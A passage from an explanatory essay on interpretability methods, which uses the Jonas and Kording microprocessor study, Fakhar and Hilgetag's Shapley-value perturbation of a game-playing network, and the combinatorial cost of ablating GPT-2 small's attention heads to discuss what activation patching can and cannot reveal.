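The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms revealed little about the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly showed that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds results, but missed an influence in the other direction. A method that summarised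 all the transistors in six patterns picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording suggest that breaking transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. An experimenter could run two short programs that differ only in whether they add two numbers, then look for transistors that matter in only one of them. A good pair of prompts for patching works the same way. Jonas and Kording also suggest that better theory would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

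*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* treats the result as support for studying behaviour first, because the interventions alone couldn't explain how the processor worked. In response, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that success would mean producing a summary of the computation that is both faithful and economical. By that standard, a list of 3,510 broken transistors and their effects is accurate but not economical.

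Others question how far the comparison extends to brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a damaged chip either crashes or runs, while brain damage more often changes behaviour slightly, so mapping a brain's parts may teach researchers more than mapping a chip's. It adds that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulating small groups of units chosen for their function. Language models are closer to brains in how they respond to damage, since an ablation can shift a logit difference slightly without changing the answer.

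Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of breaking one part at a time. They evolved a tiny network to play Space Invaders and removed its neurons and connections, singly and in combinations. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections barely changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other connection.

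Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, the neuron wins too often and the player stands still. Also removing the excitatory input, or removing the whole neuron, restores the score.

To rank the parts, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added to an empty network. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron. Because the Shapley value is an average, it can be the same in networks that work differently. A and B each get 0.5 both in the toy network where either is enough and in the one that needs both.

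### The cost of testing every combination

Each part can be intact or removed, so N parts give 2^N combinations. A network of 19 neurons has 524,288 combinations, and Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orderings of the neurons instead of testing them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 combinations. At a million runs per second, testing every combination on a single prompt would take about 5 × 10^19 times the age of the universe.

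Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of patching a set of heads can include a separate term for every subset of two or more, so removing heads singly and in pairs may not be enough. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, reports that in the worst case the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even an approximate understanding can be unattainable.

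These results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be much simpler. An experimenter can also use a hypothesis to reduce the work. If the hypothesis sorts GPT-2 small's heads into seven groups with different functions, there are only 128 combinations of whole groups to test. With 500 prompts, that takes 64,000 runs, which is practical on one machine. But this shortcut depends on the grouping, and it would miss two heads in the same group that cancel each other unless the experimenter also patched some heads separately.
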